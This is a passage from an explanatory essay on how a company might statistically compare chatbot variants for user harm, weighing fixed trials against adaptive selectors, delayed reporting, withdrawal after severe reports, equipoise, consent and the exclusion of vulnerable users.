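Other evidence, such as the complaint-processing times and tested safety scores discussed earlier, should transfer more easily. The company can also turn the conversations behind past harms into test questions for every new variant. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models' weights, the numbers that define how a model behaves. A company that keeps these weights can run new tests on an old model and compare it with its successor, but it cannot recover outcomes from users it never followed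 up.

### A fixed trial or an adaptive selector?

The oldest argument for a fixed trial is based on there being a finite number of people to treat. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) describes a 1963 model in which half the patients in a trial get the worse treatment and everyone afterwards gets whichever treatment appeared better. A longer trial makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer people to benefit from it.

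Feit and Berman calculate the best length for marketing tests. If N is the total number of customers and σ is the standard deviation of the two options' true means around a common average, the best test size for each option is

n* = √( (N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)² ) − ¾(s/σ)²

The best test size grows with the square root of the total number of users when that total is large. Suppose a company has no reason to favour either variant, expects an average harm rate of 1.5 per 1,000, and expects the two rates to differ by 1 per 1,000 on average. With prompt and complete reporting, it should test each variant on about 20,000 users if it will serve one million in total, 68,000 if it will serve ten million, and 217,000 if it will serve 100 million. In Feit and Berman's marketing examples, the best tests were much smaller than the significance formula recommends, but a chatbot with many millions of users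 may need a larger test than the formula recommends.

With ten million users, this plan causes about 136 extra harms on average, roughly half during the test and half from choosing the wrong variant afterwards. Exploration on the n^(−1/4) schedule would cause about 237, even if the selector ranked the variants correctly from its first interaction. Feit and Berman also find that their plan performs almost as well as Thompson sampling, an adaptive method that is much more efficient than epsilon-greedy selection.

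The fixed trial never corrects a wrong choice. If the company tests each variant on 23,500 users and picks the one with the lower harm rate, it will wrongly pick B about 0.3% of the time and use it from then on. Even this small risk rules out strong consistency.

Delayed outcomes remove most of the advantage of adapting. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated that trials that can stop early lose at least half of their expected saving in participants once the delay exceeds a quarter of the recruitment period. They also examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months and measure each outcome after 24 weeks. With three stages, it would have recruited all 220 before the first stage's results were known, whereas a trial with no early checks would have needed only 214. Early stopping can still shorten such trials on average, but without reducing the number of people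 exposed.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, review trials that shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better. They point out that this is impossible if the outcomes arrive only after recruitment has ended, as happens when the chatbot company recruits for half a week and waits eight weeks for outcomes. They also cite simulations in which delay had almost no effect on statistical power when more than 60% of outcomes were known by the end of recruitment. With an eight-week window and steady traffic, recruitment would have to last more than 20 weeks to meet that standard.

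Adaptive selection therefore makes most sense for very rare harms. If A harmed 1 user in a million and B harmed 2, a trial would need 23.5 million users per variant, or 47 weeks at a million interactions a week. An eight-week delay would be only 17% of that time, so acting on early results could keep many later users from being given B. But few variants stay unchanged for 47 weeks.

Adaptive data is also harder to analyse. Robertson and colleagues explain that ordinary significance tests remain valid in large samples if each treatment's share of patients settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. A strongly consistent selector fails this condition because it sends B's share to 0. Setting a permanent minimum share for each variant could restore validity, but the selector would no longer be strongly consistent. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized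 Composite Endpoints* (2026) extends large-sample results for one adaptive design to late outcomes, again on the condition that delays are independent of outcomes. The extension also requires a finite average delay, so it doesn't cover harms that nobody ever reports.

With only two variants, a short fixed trial followed by a wait is usually better than adapting for harms as common as 1 in 1,000. The case for adapting is stronger when there are many variants. Robertson and colleagues find that adaptive randomisation has little scope to beat equal randomisation on every measure in two-arm trials, but more in trials with several arms.

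### Withdrawing a variant after a severe report

No company should wait for statistical significance after a credible report that a variant caused a death. But a rule that permanently withdraws a variant after one such report is not consistent. Suppose users report 1 death per ten million interactions with A and 2 with B. If traffic is evenly split, there is a one-in-three chance that the first report concerns A, in which case the company withdraws the safer variant. If A has 99% of the traffic, the chance is 98%. The company is then stuck with the worse variant, like the greedy selector described earlier. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) calls this failure "incomplete learning".

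Giving up consistency can still be right, because a single early report may be strong evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that B has a defect that kills 1 user in 10,000, and that otherwise B causes 1 reported death in ten million interactions. After 10,000 interactions, it receives one report of a death. A defective B would produce exactly one report by then with probability 37%, and a sound B with probability 0.1%, so the chance that B is defective rises from 1% to about 79%. With half a million users a week on B, waiting another week would lead to about 40 deaths in expectation. If the single report arrived after ten million interactions instead, it would be almost no evidence of this defect, because the defect would have caused about 1,000 deaths by then.

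The rule should therefore compare the number of severe reports with the number of interactions, and it should be strictest for a new variant. Immediate withdrawal is easiest to justify when the harm is irreversible and the company has an established alternative. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but its exception for safety concerns leaves room for immediate withdrawal.

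The company can often keep the long-run guarantee by suspending a variant instead of withdrawing it for good, because a finite interruption does not change the limit. After an investigation, the company could return the variant to a small share of traffic. If the investigation confirms a lethal defect, though, the company would learn nothing useful by exposing more people to it and should accept the loss of consistency.

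### When is it right to randomise?

In medicine, the usual justification for assigning people at random is uncertainty about which option is better, known as equipoise. Robertson and colleagues distinguish two versions. Theoretical equipoise means the individual investigator is uncertain. Clinical equipoise, which Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987, requires only honest disagreement among experts.

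Critics object that adaptive randomisation destroys equipoise, because once the algorithm favours one treatment, assigning anyone to the other looks like knowingly giving them worse care. Robertson and colleagues reply that the assignment probabilities do not represent one person's beliefs, and that experts can honestly disagree without being evenly divided. This is a good defence of a selector in its early stages but a much weaker one later. With prompt outcomes, the n^(−1/4) selector has as much evidence as the basic trial after about 280,000 interactions. It then assigns another 26,000 of the first million users to B, causing about 26 extra harms. To stay consistent, it must keep assigning users to B indefinitely, even after the uncertainty that justified doing so is gone. A company that took equipoise seriously would have to stop exploring once the experts agreed, unless it had reason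 to think the harm rates had changed.

The number of people who stand to benefit, which trial statisticians call the patient horizon, also matters. Robertson and colleagues contrast coronary artery disease, where nearly all the people who will benefit are outside the trial, with a rare childhood cancer, where many of them are in it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may still have a small horizon, because the relevant number is how many people will use the variants after the answer arrives. If the company has replaced both variants by then, it cannot justify the exposure by the benefit to their later users.

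Randomising users also requires their consent. Robertson and colleagues report that patients often struggle to understand or recall what they agreed to even in ordinary trials, and that changing assignment probabilities are harder to explain. Telling people the current probabilities may also reveal which treatment is ahead. A user who learned that B appeared to double the risk of harm would have little reason to accept even a 2% chance of getting it. A company could randomise only volunteers who had agreed to try experimental versions. The comparison would be fair among those volunteers, but they might be more experienced or more sceptical than other users, and so less likely to act on a dangerous answer.

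The strongest reply to these objections is that companies expose people to new models anyway. If the company replaced A with B for eight weeks, B would cause 8,000 extra harms at a million interactions a week, compared with about 270 in the trial. The company would also learn less, because it could only compare B's users with people who had used A earlier. But this reply works only if the company would otherwise have released B to everyone, and it could instead have tested B for longer or not released it. Even if a full release would be worse, the company would still need to tell users about a trial.

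Excluding vulnerable users, such as children or people in acute distress, from the trial protects them only if the company keeps them on the established variant until it has separate evidence about which variant is safer for them. That evidence could come from expert testing or from a small, closely supervised trial to which participants consent separately. Suppose A harms 1 in 1,000 users of every kind, while a new variant, C, harms 0.5 in 1,000 of most users but 10 in 1,000 of those in distress. C would appear twice as safe as A in a trial that excluded people in distress. If the company then gave C to everyone, the risk to people in distress would be ten times what it was with A.
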